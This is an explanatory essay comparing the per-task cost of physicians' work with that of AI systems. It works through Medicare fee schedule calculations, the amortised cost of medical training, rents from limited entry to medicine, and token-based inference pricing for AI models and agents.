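# Pricing expertise by the task when AI competes with trained professionals

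## What does it mean to price expertise by the task?

Professionals are usually paid a salary or an hourly rate. Pricing expertise by the task means putting a price on one piece of their work instead, such as reading a chest X-ray or answering a patient's question about a drug. For a long time this mostly concerned insurers and hospital accountants, but AI systems can now do many of the same tasks. An AI system can answer a medical question for a few cents of computing, while the physician who would otherwise answer it trained for more than a decade. Much of the argument about AI and the professions rests on some version of this comparison, which seems to settle who will answer medical questions in future.

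Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, applied a per-task comparison to energy at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*, reports that he responded to a question about AI's electricity needs by saying that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human", including some 20 years of life and the food eaten in that time. He thought a fair comparison would leave out that training and measure the energy a person uses to answer one question against the energy an already trained model uses to answer the same question. On that basis, he said, AI has probably caught up.

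In June 2025, Altman put the energy use of each ChatGPT query at about 0.34 watt-hours. A resting adult uses roughly 100 watts, so that energy would sustain a person for about twelve seconds, and few people can answer a medical question properly in that time. The comparison favours Altman, though his figure predates GPT-5 and its successors, and harder queries use more. But the physician would have burned those calories anyway, so sending the question to a chatbot saves no food. Answering it does take her time, which is expensive for reasons that have very little to do with calories.

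### Which costs count

A *task* is one unit of work with a recognisable result, such as reading one scan. A *job* is a bundle of tasks. A radiologist reads scans, but also performs biopsies, advises surgeons and teaches trainees. AI use is measured in *tokens*, small chunks of text that are often only part of a word, so "cardiomyopathy" may be several tokens. The *inference cost* is the cost of running a trained model once on a given task, such as drafting a patient's hospital discharge letter.

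*Marginal cost* is the cost of providing one more unit of a good or service. For a clinic that is already open and staffed, the marginal cost of another flu shot is the vaccine and a few minutes of a nurse's time. A *sunk cost* is money or time already spent that can't be recovered, like the tuition a fifty-year-old surgeon paid in her twenties. An *opportunity cost* is the value of the best alternative given up. When a cardiologist spends an hour on insurance forms, the opportunity cost is the value of seeing patients in that hour. *Substitution* means AI doing work that people would otherwise have been paid to do, and it can be limited to a single task. Software that grades photographs of the retina substitutes for an eye doctor's reading of them, but the eye doctor still operates on cataracts.

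Altman's test follows the familiar economic advice to ignore sunk costs and compare marginal ones. The advice is sound for a hospital deciding who should read tonight's scans. The radiologist's residency (her years of supervised specialty training) and the model's training run are both over, and the hospital can't recover the cost of either, whichever it picks. It is bad advice for a 22-year-old thinking about medical school, because her decade of training still lies ahead and she will go through with it only if she expects her later earnings to cover the cost. A company deciding whether to train its next model has the same problem. A hospital can therefore use running costs to decide who should do the task tonight, but nobody can use them to predict whether there will be new radiologists in 2040.

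A radiologist's training may be a sunk cost, but the next ten minutes she spends on tonight's scans still cost far more than the electricity in the reading room, because she could spend them on other work that someone would pay for. To compete on price, an AI system has to read the scans for less than that forgone payment. In most professions the payment is hard to observe, since lawyers, for example, tend to bill by the hour and engineers draw salaries. American medicine is unusual in that a government agency publishes a price for each task.

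### How Medicare sets a price

Medicare is the US federal health insurance program for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. Until 1992 it based its payments on what physicians charged. Since then it has used a national list of payments called the Physician Fee Schedule, on the principle that a payment should vary with the resources a service uses. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs the program, revises the schedule every year. The American Medical Association, the largest organisation of US physicians, maintains the roughly 10,000 billing codes. According to the association, most other American payers use the same system, so Medicare's relative prices also affect payments for many patients outside the program.

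The calculation has three steps.

1. CMS assigns each service three amounts of *relative value units* (RVUs), which are points that mean something only in relation to the points of other services. Work RVUs stand for the physician's own effort. Practice-expense RVUs stand for staff, rent and equipment, and malpractice RVUs for liability insurance. On average, work makes up 51 percent of the total, practice expense 45 percent and malpractice 4 percent.
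2. CMS multiplies each of the three amounts by a local index, because rent and wages are higher in Manhattan than in rural Kansas.
3. CMS adds up the results and multiplies the sum by the *conversion factor*, a single dollar amount per RVU.

Written out:

Fee = (work RVUs × local work index + practice-expense RVUs × local expense index + malpractice RVUs × local malpractice index) × conversion factor

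For most physicians the conversion factor is $33.40 in 2026 and will be $32.63 in 2027, a fall of 2.31 percent. Clinicians in certain payment models that hold them accountable for the cost and quality of care get slightly more ($33.57, then $32.95). The factor is falling mainly because a 2.5 percent raise that Congress granted for 2026 only will expire, not because of any change in how physicians work. Kent's *The 2027 physician fee schedule final rule* describes two smaller adjustments: an increase of 0.25 percent that the law prescribes, and a cut of 0.12 percent for "budget neutrality", the legal requirement that CMS's changes to RVUs leave total Medicare spending within $20 million of what it would otherwise have been. The full calculation is $33.4009 ÷ 1.025 × 1.0025 × 0.9988 = $32.6286.

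Congress could still replace the expired money. It had not done so by 19 November, when the health-policy research organisation KFF published *Medicare Physician Payments* (2026), but KFF expected the matter to come up in the session after the elections. Physicians have little room to make up the difference themselves because they generally cannot charge Medicare patients more (Blake, *New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors*, 2026).

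All this makes the fee an administered price, and probably a low one. The AMA's *2027 Medicare Physician Payment Schedule and Quality Payment Program Proposed Rule Summary* (2026) noted that practice costs were officially forecast to grow 2.5 percent in 2027, while the conversion factor was about to fall. The AMA lobbies for higher fees, but the commission that advises Congress on Medicare also recommended higher physician rates in 2026, to bring payments closer to the cost of providing care. Using the Medicare fee as the human price that AI has to beat therefore, if anything, sets that price too low.

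### The input that Congress left out

The points go back to William Hsiao, a Harvard economist who wanted fees to reflect the resources behind each service. Hsiao and Stason (1979) made an early attempt in *Toward developing a relative value scale for medical and surgical services*. They based relative values mainly on the time and complexity of each service, with allowances for overhead and the opportunity cost of training. They concluded that existing payments undervalued office visits four- to five-fold on average relative to surgery. Even after they adjusted for complexity, payment in 1978 ranged from $40 an hour for general practitioners to $200 for surgical specialists.

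Medicare's administrators later funded a full study, and Hsiao's model for it had three inputs. Cromwell, McCall and colleagues (2007), in *Assessment of the potential impact of productivity changes on Medicare RVUs*, list them as total work, an index of practice costs for each specialty, and an index of the amortized opportunity cost of specialty training. A physician who spends extra years learning a specialty gives up what she could have earned in practice during those years. Hsiao's model, proposed in the 1980s, amortized that loss by spreading it, with interest, over the working life that follows, so that the price of each service would include a small part of the cost of training.

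Most of the effort went into measuring work, and AMA's *The Physician Work Component* describes the method. The researchers defined work as time, technical skill and physical effort, mental effort and judgement, and the stress of possibly harming the patient. They had tried to measure time and intensity separately, with poor results, so they asked physicians for one overall rating. In telephone interviews, nearly 2,000 physicians in 18 specialties each rated about 25 services against a standard service from their own field, which was set at 100 points. A service that took twice the work got 200. About 1,900 physicians in 15 more specialties later did the same.

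As a result, each specialty had its own scale, so panels of about ten physicians, each from a different specialty, looked for services that could link the scales. They judged, for instance, that inserting a particular dialysis catheter (a kidney specialist's task) involved as much work as removing a two-centimetre breast lump for biopsy (a general surgeon's).

Reviewers for the AMA and for a federal payment commission praised the Harvard study's measurement of work but found many flaws elsewhere. According to the AMA's account, the law that created the new system therefore left out the study's method for practice costs and its training component. The account singles out the inaccurate measurement of practice costs but gives no separate objection to the training index, so it is unclear whether reviewers disliked the idea or only the numbers. CMS moved to resource-based values for practice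 costs between 1999 and 2002, but training never got its own line in the schedule.

The schedule must pay for training indirectly to some degree, because its definition of work includes skill and judgement, and physicians presumably give high ratings to services that take years to learn. But the panels matched services across specialties by equal work, and the procedure adds no points for a physician's longer training. A physician has to recover the cost of her training from the work portion of her fees, which also covers her pay for the day.

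The same definition makes the schedule awkward to apply to software, which has no stress or physical effort to rate. CMS has begun to face this problem. For 2027, it proposed setting no national RVUs for ten codes for algorithmic analysis of laboratory tests. The regional contractors that process Medicare claims would set the price instead.

### One office visit, worked through

In American medicine, billing code 99213 covers a routine office visit of 20 to 29 minutes by a patient the practice already knows, for a problem of low complexity, typically something like a check on well-controlled blood pressure. *Comparison 2025 vs 2026 Office Based Medicare Payments* (2025), an American Academy of Ophthalmology table based on CMS data, lists the visit at 2.85 relative value units (RVUs) in 2026 when it takes place in a physician's own office. At $33.4009 per RVU, the Medicare fee without local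 adjustment is 2.85 × $33.4009 = $95.19.

Of the 2.85 units, 1.30 are for work, a figure that appears on a price-lookup page, *CPT 99213 Evaluation & Management*. The other 1.55 cover practice expense and malpractice insurance together. In dollars:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027, if RVUs stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total RVUs | 2.75 | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| Conversion factor | $32.35 | $33.40 | $32.63 |
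| Physician's work (1.30 RVUs) | $42.05 | $43.42 | $42.42 |
| Practice expense and malpractice | $46.90 | $51.77 | $50.57 |
| Fee | $88.95 | $95.19 | $92.99 |

Less than half of the fee pays for the physician. At 20 minutes a visit, the work portion comes to about $2.17 a minute, or $130 an hour, which has to cover her pay and any remaining debt from her training. The rest of the fee keeps the office running. An AI system that took over the physician's part of the visit but left the receptionist, the nurse and the lease in place would compete for $43, and one that did only some of her part would compete for less.

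The table also shows that a fee can be only loosely tied to the work behind it. The fee for the visit rose $6.24 between 2025 and 2026, but only $1.37 of that was for work. Most of the rest came from a change in how CMS allocates overhead, which moved money from services in hospitals to services in physicians' offices. The 2027 figure is provisional because CMS is revising its overhead formula again. Under the July proposal, a service's practice-expense units could change by no more than 5 percent in a year, which for this visit is at most about $2.50 either way.

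The payment also depends on where the visit takes place. D3rx's *CPT Code 99212* shows that a slightly shorter and simpler visit, code 99212, pays $59.45 in an office and $31.06 in a hospital setting. The hospital rate is lower because the hospital bills for its overhead separately. The physician's work units are 0.70 in both places.

### Paying less when the work gets faster

If technology lets a physician do a task in less time, a fee schedule based on resources ought to pay less for it. In 2026 CMS began to act on that idea with an "efficiency adjustment," which cuts 2.5 percent from most services' work RVUs and from the official estimates of the minutes a physician spends on the service itself. According to MGMA's *Work RVU Efficiency Adjustment* (2025), a summary from an association of medical practice managers, CMS reasoned that its time estimates had become too high as technology improved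 and clinicians gained experience with their procedures.

The 2.5 percent reduction is the sum of five years of productivity figures from the Medicare Economic Index, the government's measure of growth in physicians' practice costs. CMS did not time the procedures. The figures describe the whole economy, so CMS is assuming that surgeons and radiologists speed up by about half a percent a year, the same as other workers. The reduction covers 91 percent of services and will recur every three years. A procedure with 10 work RVUs loses 0.25 RVUs, or $8.35. Ten such reductions would lower its work value by 22 percent.

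The adjustment does not apply to the example visit, because CMS exempted services it pays for by time, including office visits. A visit defined as lasting 20 minutes can hardly get faster. CMS also exempted maternity care, brand-new codes and anything on its list of services that physicians may provide by video. The visit's price even rises a little, because budget neutrality requires CMS to offset the points it removes from procedures with a higher conversion factor for all services. In 2026 that correction, which also reflects changes to individual codes, was worth 0.49 percent, or about 46 cents on the visit. The adjustment therefore moves money from procedures to visits and saves Medicare little. CMS intended this shift. In a fact sheet quoted in Open Minds' *Final Medicare Physician Fee Schedule For 2026 Includes Policies To Address Undervaluation*, the agency criticized the long-standing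 overvaluation of certain procedures and undervaluation of time-intensive care, much as Hsiao and Stason had in 1979.

Physicians object to the cut partly because they consider it unfair and partly because they doubt the evidence for it. In *2026 Medicare Physician Payment Schedule and Quality Payment Program Final Rule* (2025), the AMA notes that hospitals and other Medicare providers also face a productivity deduction, but theirs is subtracted from an annual increase for rising costs, which physicians don't get. The AMA also found the 2.5 percent figure hard to reproduce, because the agencies that produce the underlying data overwrite them every few months, and it questions whether an economy-wide figure should apply to medicine at all. The cut applies even to services whose times physicians had reported in surveys within the past year. In *What to expect from the 2026 Medicare Physician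 Fee Schedule*, the AMA warns that the 2026 cuts could lower the quality of care and worsen health outcomes.

The objection about evidence seems the stronger of the two. The missing cost increase concerns the general level of fees, which Congress could fix by raising the conversion factor, and has no bearing on whether a given operation now takes less time. A uniform percentage cut, however, will be too small for a task that software has shortened by half and too large for one that takes as long as it did in 1995. CMS replies, in effect, that the alternative is worse. Its *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026) calls the AMA's surveys of work and expenses unreliable, citing low response rates and estimates that clash with other data where other data exist. The AMA's latest survey of practice costs did have a response rate of only 6.8 percent. Each side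 distrusts the other's numbers, and neither has a reliable record of how long physicians' tasks now take.

CMS proposed no change to the efficiency adjustment for 2027, and the next round is due in 2029 under the three-year cycle. The 2027 rule does change the price of tasks that one physician does together. When an office visit and a minor procedure fall on the same day, Medicare will pay 20 percent less for the cheaper of the two, on the grounds that the procedure's price already covers some of the same clinical work. The July proposal was for a 50 percent cut. The AMA opposed the idea, arguing that the procedures most affected are already valued only for the work beyond the visit.

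A similar dispute surrounds surgery, where a single fee covers the operation and follow-up visits for up to 90 days. CMS says several years of data show that many of those visits never happen, but the AMA says CMS's data collection was flawed. In both cases, the two sides disagree about where one task stops and the next begins. The list of codes makes this look simpler than it is, and the question returns whenever someone proposes giving one of a physician's tasks to a machine.

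## What does it cost to train a physician, and how much of that falls on each visit?

Hsiao's model included the cost of training in the price of every medical service, but the fee schedule that Congress enacted left it out. A rough estimate from current figures puts the missing amount at about $13 for a routine office visit, which has a Medicare fee of $95.

An American physician spends four years in college, four in medical school and at least three in residency. The estimate starts with medical school because most careers a future physician might otherwise choose also require a college degree.

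### Adding up the cost

Median tuition and fees at medical schools are $43,648 a year for state residents at public schools and $74,661 a year at private schools, according to 2025–26 survey data from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), as given in Northwestern's *Understanding cost of professional schools*. At those prices, four years cost about $175,000 at a public school and $299,000 at a private one. The totals people usually quote, $297,745 and $408,150, include living expenses. Those don't belong in the cost of training, because a student would need food and a room in any career. The salary she gives up to study would have paid for them, so counting both would count the same money twice.

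The salary she gives up is harder to estimate, because nobody can observe what a medical student would have earned elsewhere. A cautious assumption is $65,100 a year, the median pay of a first-year resident in AAMC's *Medical Student Education* (2024). On that assumption, she loses about $260,000 in pay over four years of medical school and nothing during residency, when she earns as much as she would have elsewhere. A student who could have earned $100,000 a year in software or finance loses $400,000 during medical school and about $35,000 in each year of residency.

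Most of the public money goes into residency. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Support for Graduate Medical Education* (2025) estimates federal spending at about $29 billion a year, of which Medicare provides $21.2 billion. About 158,000 residents were in training in 2023–24, so the average is roughly $184,000 per resident per year. The money goes mainly to hospitals, to help pay the salaries of residents and their supervisors and to compensate for the slower consultations and extra tests that come with teaching.

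The table adds these up for a family physician who attended a public school and did a three-year residency, and for a surgeon who attended a private school, trained for seven more years and had the better-paid alternative.

| Cost | Family physician | Surgeon | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuition and fees | $175,000 | $299,000 | Student and family |
| Pay forgone in medical school | $260,000 | $400,000 | Student |
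| Pay forgone in residency | $0 | $245,000 | Student |
| Federal money for residency | $551,000 | $1,285,000 | Taxpayers |
| Total | $986,000 | $2,229,000 | |

The federal line is the least reliable, because the amount a program pays per resident generally has no link to the cost of training, according to a separate Congressional Research Service presentation. Medicare's basic rate for a primary care resident ranges from $17,000 to $307,000, and the formula behind these payments is almost 40 years old (Mansell and Schwartzman 2026, *More doctors where they're needed*). Residents also treat patients, so part of the $184,000 buys medical care that someone would have had to provide anyway. But the table omits what states, hospitals and donors contribute to residency, and the state subsidies that keep public tuition low. About $1 million is a reasonable round number for the family physician,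 but the true figure could be several hundred thousand dollars higher or lower.

On these figures, taxpayers bear more than half of the cost in both cases. They can also end up covering part of the student's share, because she pays much of it with federal loans that may later be forgiven. Among 2024 graduates, 71 percent had education debt, with a median of $205,000. A borrower who postpones payments during a three-year residency and then pays over ten years repays about $372,000 in all. In the AAMC's example, a borrower who instead works for a public or non-profit employer that qualifies her for loan forgiveness repays $133,000, and the government writes off about $243,000.

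Students will probably find it harder to finance their share. Becker's Hospital Review's *10 medical schools where graduates incur the most, least debt* (2025) reports that a new law caps federal loans to medical students at $200,000 from July 2026 and ends the program that let them borrow up to the full cost of attendance. The cap is less than half the median four-year cost at a private school.

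### From a career to a visit

To spread the total over a career, treat it as a debt that the physician pays off in equal yearly instalments, like a mortgage, and divide each instalment by the number of visits in a year:

Cost per task = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / q

K is the training cost, r the interest rate, n the number of years in practice and q the number of tasks per year. This example uses a training cost of $1 million, 3 percent interest, 30 years in practice and 4,000 visits a year.

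1. Over 30 years at 3 percent, (1.03)^−30 = 0.412, and 1 − 0.412 = 0.588.
2. The yearly instalment is $1,000,000 × 0.03 / 0.588, or about $51,000.
3. Divided among 4,000 visits, that is $12.75 each.

Without interest, the same million spread over 120,000 visits would be $8.33 each.

The assumption of 4,000 visits a year is plausible. At 20 minutes each, they take 1,333 hours. *The Earnings and Labor Supply of U.S. Physicians* (Gottlieb, Polyakova et al., 2025) found that physicians typically work about 50 hours a week, or some 2,400 hours in a 48-week year. The visits would fill a little over half of that and leave the rest for notes, phone calls and test results. A physician with half as many visits would have to recover twice as much of the training cost from each one.

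The interest rate matters almost as much. Three percent is a reasonable rate for a government, but federal loans to medical students carried at least 8.08 percent in 2024–25. The next table uses the totals above and assumes 30 years of practice with 4,000 visits a year.

| Training cost per visit | At 3 percent | At 8 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Family physician, all costs | $13 | $22 |
| Family physician, her own costs only | $6 | $10 |
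| Surgeon, all costs | $28 | $49 |
| Surgeon, her own costs only | $12 | $21 |

The formula treats the whole cost as due on the first day of practice, but tuition is due years earlier. Adding interest during training raises the family physician's $13 to $14 and her $22 to $28. The surgeon's $49 rises to $75, mostly because she starts practice so late. The surgeon's figures show how the total grows with longer training, but they are a poor guide to the cost of a visit because surgeons earn much of their income from operations.

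At 3 percent, the cost of the family physician's training is about 13 percent of the $95 fee, or about 30 percent of the $43 that pays for her own work. Taxpayers cover part of that cost, so she only has to recover her own share from her patients. That takes $6 to $10 of the $43, or a little more with interest during training. The rest pays for her time and possibly for something else.

### When the training is already paid for

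When a clinic decides whether software should handle its blood-pressure checks, its physician's training is a sunk cost, so the choice depends on what she would otherwise do with the 20 minutes each check takes. If patients are waiting, she can see one of them, and Medicare values that time at $43. Physicians' earnings give a similar figure. Primary care physicians aged 40 to 55 averaged about $282,000 in 2017, which over 2,400 hours is $118 an hour, or $39 for 20 minutes. If she is on a salary and her afternoon is half empty, the clinic pays her the same either way, and the software saves it almost nothing that day. The cost of having her do the check can therefore be anywhere from about zero to $43 or more.

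Physicians' behaviour fits this reasoning. Using changes in Medicare's payment rates, Gottlieb and colleagues found that a 10 percent rise in the price of a procedure led physicians to do about 4 percent more of it in the short run. Physicians past their peak earning years also put off retirement when their incomes rose. Their training costs had not changed in either case, so they were responding to what the next hour of work would pay.

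The $13 therefore doesn't help decide who should do the next visit. It also doesn't set a minimum price for a practising physician's work, since she could lose all of it and still find the visit worth doing. If training had been free and the whole $13 came off the fee, software would still have to compete with the other $30 of her work portion.

### When the training still lies ahead

Only her own part of the cost matters to a 22-year-old choosing a career, because she doesn't pay for the residency program. For the family physician, that part is $435,000. With interest, it grows to about $504,000 at 3 percent, or $639,000 at 8 percent, by the time she starts practice. To recover it over 30 years, she has to earn more each year than she would in her next-best career, by about $26,000 at the lower rate and about $57,000 at the higher one.

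These figures also depend on how long she expects the career to last. If she thinks AI will make her skills unsaleable after 15 years, the $26,000 becomes $42,000. Someone who fears this may rationally choose another career even though physicians' current pay is excellent.

The calculation gives her a minimum, but she can't use it to predict what physicians will earn in 2040 or how much she would enjoy the work. Physicians' earnings also vary far less than those of the general population, according to *What Is the Financial Return to Being a Physician?*, a 2019 conference abstract by Gottlieb, Polyakova and colleagues. A cautious student might accept lower average pay in exchange for that lower risk.

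The government decides how many residents to support, so the federal money for each new resident is also a future cost to the government. A full comparison of AI with the next generation of physicians would have to include that cost and the cost of training the next generation of models.

### Pay that comes from scarcity

If anyone able and willing could become a physician, pay should settle near the level that covers training, effort and risk. Higher pay would attract more entrants, and their competition would bring it down. When something limits entry, physicians are scarcer and their pay can stay above that level. Economists call the excess a *rent*.

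In *Income from Independent Professional Practice* (1954, first published in 1945), Milton Friedman and Simon Kuznets tried to measure the cost of medical training by comparing physicians with dentists. They found that physicians earned about 32 percent more than dentists in the early 1930s, roughly $4,100 a year against $3,100, and trained for about three years longer. The chapter *Incomes in the Five Professions* explains that the longer training could justify a gap of about 17 percent. At 4 percent interest, income must be 12.5 percent higher to make up for a three-year delay (1.04³ = 1.125), and extra fees and a shorter working life account for the rest.

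Friedman and Kuznets guessed that the other differences between medicine and dentistry, such as how much incomes varied and how pleasant the work was, would if anything have made physicians' pay lower than dentists'. They attributed the remaining gap, about half of the total, to the difficulty of getting into medicine. Medical schools turned down 40 to 50 percent of applicants each year, and about a third of all applicants never got in. Friedman and Kuznets said this difficulty could reflect high standards for students, high standards for schools, or a deliberate effort to keep the number of physicians down, but they could not judge which mattered most.

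C. Reinold Noyes, a director of the research bureau that published the book, added a dissent. He doubted that medicine and dentistry call for the same ability, and he noted that the typical physician earned about the same as the typical dentist. The gap in the averages came from a group of highly paid physicians, most of them specialists, and at that time any practising physician could specialize. His objection is serious because Friedman and Kuznets compared two different groups of people, and adjusting for years of training cannot rule out that one group was more talented.

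A later study avoided this problem because the Netherlands chose its medical students by lottery. Ketel, Leuven and colleagues (2013), in *The returns to medical school in a regulated labor market*, used tax records up to 2010 to follow 25,491 people who first applied between 1988 and 1999. The education minister capped places at 1,458 a year at first and later at 1,815, based on how many specialists the professional associations were willing to train. Applicants with better school grades had better odds, but the choice was random among those with similar grades, so winners and losers with the same grades should have been equally talented on average.

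The comparison still needed a correction because 41 percent of losers applied again and eventually finished medical school, and 17 percent of winners had not finished by 2010. With grades taken into account, winning the first lottery raised the chance of becoming a doctor by about 39 percentage points. The researchers used only this difference to estimate how medical school affects earnings, so their results describe people whose career depended on the draw.

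Six years after the lottery, while still studying, the future doctors earned about €11,000 less that year than they would have in another career. Two years later they earned €20,000 more. The advantage shrank to about €8,000 during specialist training, then grew to about €39,000 a year after 22 years. *The returns to medical school* (2016), the final version of the study, reports earnings at least 20 percent higher in every year after graduation and almost 50 percent higher after 22 years.

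Longer hours explain little of this. Doctors worked about 300 hours a year more than the comparison group for the first four years after medical school, and about 100 hours more after that. The extra years of study don't explain it either, since the estimate already includes the pay they lost while studying, and Dutch tuition was only about €1,000 a year. Discounted to the time of the lottery, the gain over a whole career was worth about €1.15 million at 2 percent, €495,000 at 5 percent and €146,000 at 10 percent. These lifetime figures are less certain than the yearly ones because the last 24 years of each career are projected.

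Ketel and colleagues conclude that most of the gain is a rent created by the limit on places. The pay might instead compensate doctors for stress or night work, which the study did not measure directly. But 69 percent of rejected first-time applicants tried again the next year, which would be odd if they needed extra pay to accept the job. *Do Dutch Dentists Extract Monopoly Rents?*, a later study by Ketel, Leuven and colleagues, found that dentists, whose numbers are also limited, earn around €50,000 more in most years after graduation than they would in their next-best profession. It again attributed the gain to limited supply.

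If AI pushed physicians' pay down, the number of new physicians could hold steady for some time, because pay that is high due to scarcity can fall a long way before people stop entering. A Dutch doctor who earns almost 50 percent more than she would have in another career could lose nearly a third of her pay before the two careers paid the same. In the United States, around 50,000 people a year apply to MD-granting schools and about 45 percent get in, so many applicants could give up on medicine before the schools had empty places. Lower pay might first change who enters, since Gottlieb and colleagues found that better-paid specialties attract physicians with higher test scores.

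## What does it cost an AI system to do an expert's task?

Medicare values the physician's own part of a routine visit at about $43. The computing for an AI system that took over that part would cost between less than half a cent and a couple of dollars, depending on the model and how the clinic used it. AI developers publish prices per token, so a clinic has to work out the cost per task itself.

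### From tokens to a bill

Developers charge one price for the tokens a model reads (input) and a higher one for the tokens it writes (output). With prices in dollars per million tokens, the inference cost of a task is:

Cost = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) ÷ 1,000,000

Suppose that for a blood-pressure check the system reads 20,000 tokens, which cover the patient's record, the clinic's instructions and whatever the patient types. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *Pricing* that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens, so this is about eight web pages of text. The system then writes 4,000 tokens of questions, advice and notes, including any reasoning it writes out before it answers, which the clinic pays for even though the patient may never see it.

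The visit costs 20 cents at illustrative prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The other rows of the table use list prices from late 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic charged the same for comparable models.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Reading | Writing | Visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative | $5 / $25 | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| Frontier: GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $0.16 | $0.16 | $0.32 |
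| Middle: GPT-6.2 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $0.04 | $0.04 | $0.08 |
| Cheap: GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.002 | $0.002 | $0.004 |

The frontier model costs 80 times as much as the cheap one, but the physician's $43 is still more than 130 times the frontier model's price.

The way the clinic runs the visit can change these figures several-fold. A spoken visit costs more, since OpenAI charges 5 cents a minute for its live voice model, or $1 for twenty minutes. Reading a research paper of about 125,000 tokens on Fable 5.2 also adds $1, three times as much as the rest of the visit costs. But Anthropic halves its prices for work that can wait, such as summarising the records of tomorrow's patients overnight.

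The largest bills come from *agents*, AI systems that work through a task in many steps, running a search or a program at each one. The model keeps no memory between requests, so each request has to include everything that came before. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 110,000 tokens in total over a 10-step task, which costs $0.88 at $8 per million. Over a 100-step task it reads 10.1 million, which costs about $81. Developers reduce this cost by storing text the model has already processed and paying much less to reuse it. With Anthropic's storage prices, the 10-step task costs about 22 cents to read and the 100-step task about $4, or 18 times as much.

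A price per token can mislead in other ways. Anthropic warns that its newer models may divide the same text into up to 35 percent more tokens than older ones, which raises the bill at the same listed price. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra, which launched at $10 and $50, to finish tasks with fewer tokens and retries, so a model with a higher token price can be cheaper per task.

Token prices also mostly don't depend on which profession's work the model is doing. OpenAI sells a version of GPT-6.2 Astra set up for legal work at the same price as the general one. Its life-sciences model costs the same as GPT-6 Astra, but its cybersecurity model costs twice as much. An AI developer can recover the cost of one model from customers in every field, whereas a physician has to recover the cost of her training from the fees she charges.

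### Where the training cost goes

Training added about $13 to the cost of each of the family physician's visits because she could spread it over only 120,000 of them, and the next physician needs the same training. A developer trains a model once and can then run as many copies as it has computers for. If a model cost $1 billion to train and handled 10 billion tasks before a newer one replaced it, training would add 10 cents to the cost of each task.

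Those two numbers are invented, but they can be roughly checked against Anthropic's accounts. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reviews the company's filing for its stock-market listing and reports that in the June 2026 quarter Anthropic took in $2.08 for every dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure, including training new models. That spending therefore equaled 48 cents of each dollar of revenue, or about 15 cents of a 32-cent visit. In the following quarter, according to the research firm Sacra, revenue was 1.72 times that spending, which works out to about 19 cents of the same visit.

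If the visit is typical of what Anthropic sells, training added at most those 19 cents, since they also cover running the model. The 19 cents probably overstate the training cost of the models customers were using, because a company growing this fast spends more on its next models than it spent on its current ones. They leave out researchers' pay, but Anthropic made an operating profit of 8 percent in the June quarter, so 32 cents of revenue covered all the associated costs, including salaries, and left about 3 cents. Training would cost more per use for a specialised model with few users. If a developer spent $10 million on a model for a rare eye disease and doctors used it 100,000 times, the developer would have to recover $100 per use.

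An outsider cannot tell from any of this what it costs to run the model once. Sacra cautions that the revenue ratio does not establish a gross margin, because the spending covers more than serving customers. Developers also set prices for commercial reasons. In early 2025 Anthropic earned about 40 cents in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute. In July 2026 OpenAI set new prices for GPT-5.6 models that were already on sale. The fastest service for its newest models costs three times the standard price until the end of February 2027 and six times from March. That increase looks more like the end of an introductory offer than a change in the cost of computing. At the later rate, the same visit on GPT-6.2 Astra costs $1.92, compared with $0.32 at the standard price.

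For the clinic, the relevant cost is the list price, whatever the developer's own costs are. The developer's costs matter for forecasts, because a price below cost may have to rise, and a price well above cost may fall once competitors catch up.

### Why prices fall while bills rise

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen very fast. The research group Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of matching a particular score fell on six benchmarks over the three years to early 2025. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 each year, and across all the scores the yearly factor ranged from 9 to 900. Epoch AI doubted that the fastest declines, which were also the most recent, would last. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a later study based on Epoch AI's data, found a slower decline, by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year.

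Buyers' bills fall much more slowly than that, because buyers rarely stay with the same level of ability. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that the prices developers charge halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. Those are falls of 47 and 36 percent a year, far less than fivefold, but the models in each tier also improve. Anthropic's prices follow the same pattern. The example visit cost 60 cents on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, and costs 16 cents on Opus 5.5, which is also more capable. The company's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a 20 percent price cut on a model that outperforms the one before it.

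Meanwhile, the most that anyone spends on a single task has gone up. *The Price of Progress* found that much of the progress at the frontier needed models that cost more to run. Both trends can hold because a model that can finish a week-long project will use many more tokens on it than an older model used on a five-minute question. It is less clear whether AI is getting more expensive relative to the people who would otherwise do the work.

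### The dispute over hourly costs

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that they might be. He started from work by METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents on software tasks. METR reports each model's *time horizon*, which is how long human engineers take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons had been growing exponentially for years, but METR let its agents spend freely, so longer horizons might partly reflect larger budgets.

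Ord calculated hourly rates for AI models from a METR chart of the time horizon each model reached at different levels of spending, dividing the spending by the number of human hours in a task at that horizon. A software engineer cost about $120 an hour. Each model's rate was lowest at what Ord called its sweet spot, where it ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3. Beyond the sweet spot, each further gain in task length cost more. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so the budget needed rose from $10 to $240. At its limit of about an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, nearly three times as much as the engineer.

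Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially and that practical use would fall further and further behind METR's headline trend. He acknowledged that he had data on few models. He also noted that METR had only estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer models from those of o1, an expensive predecessor, so the true figures might be several times lower. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the dollar amounts are out of date.

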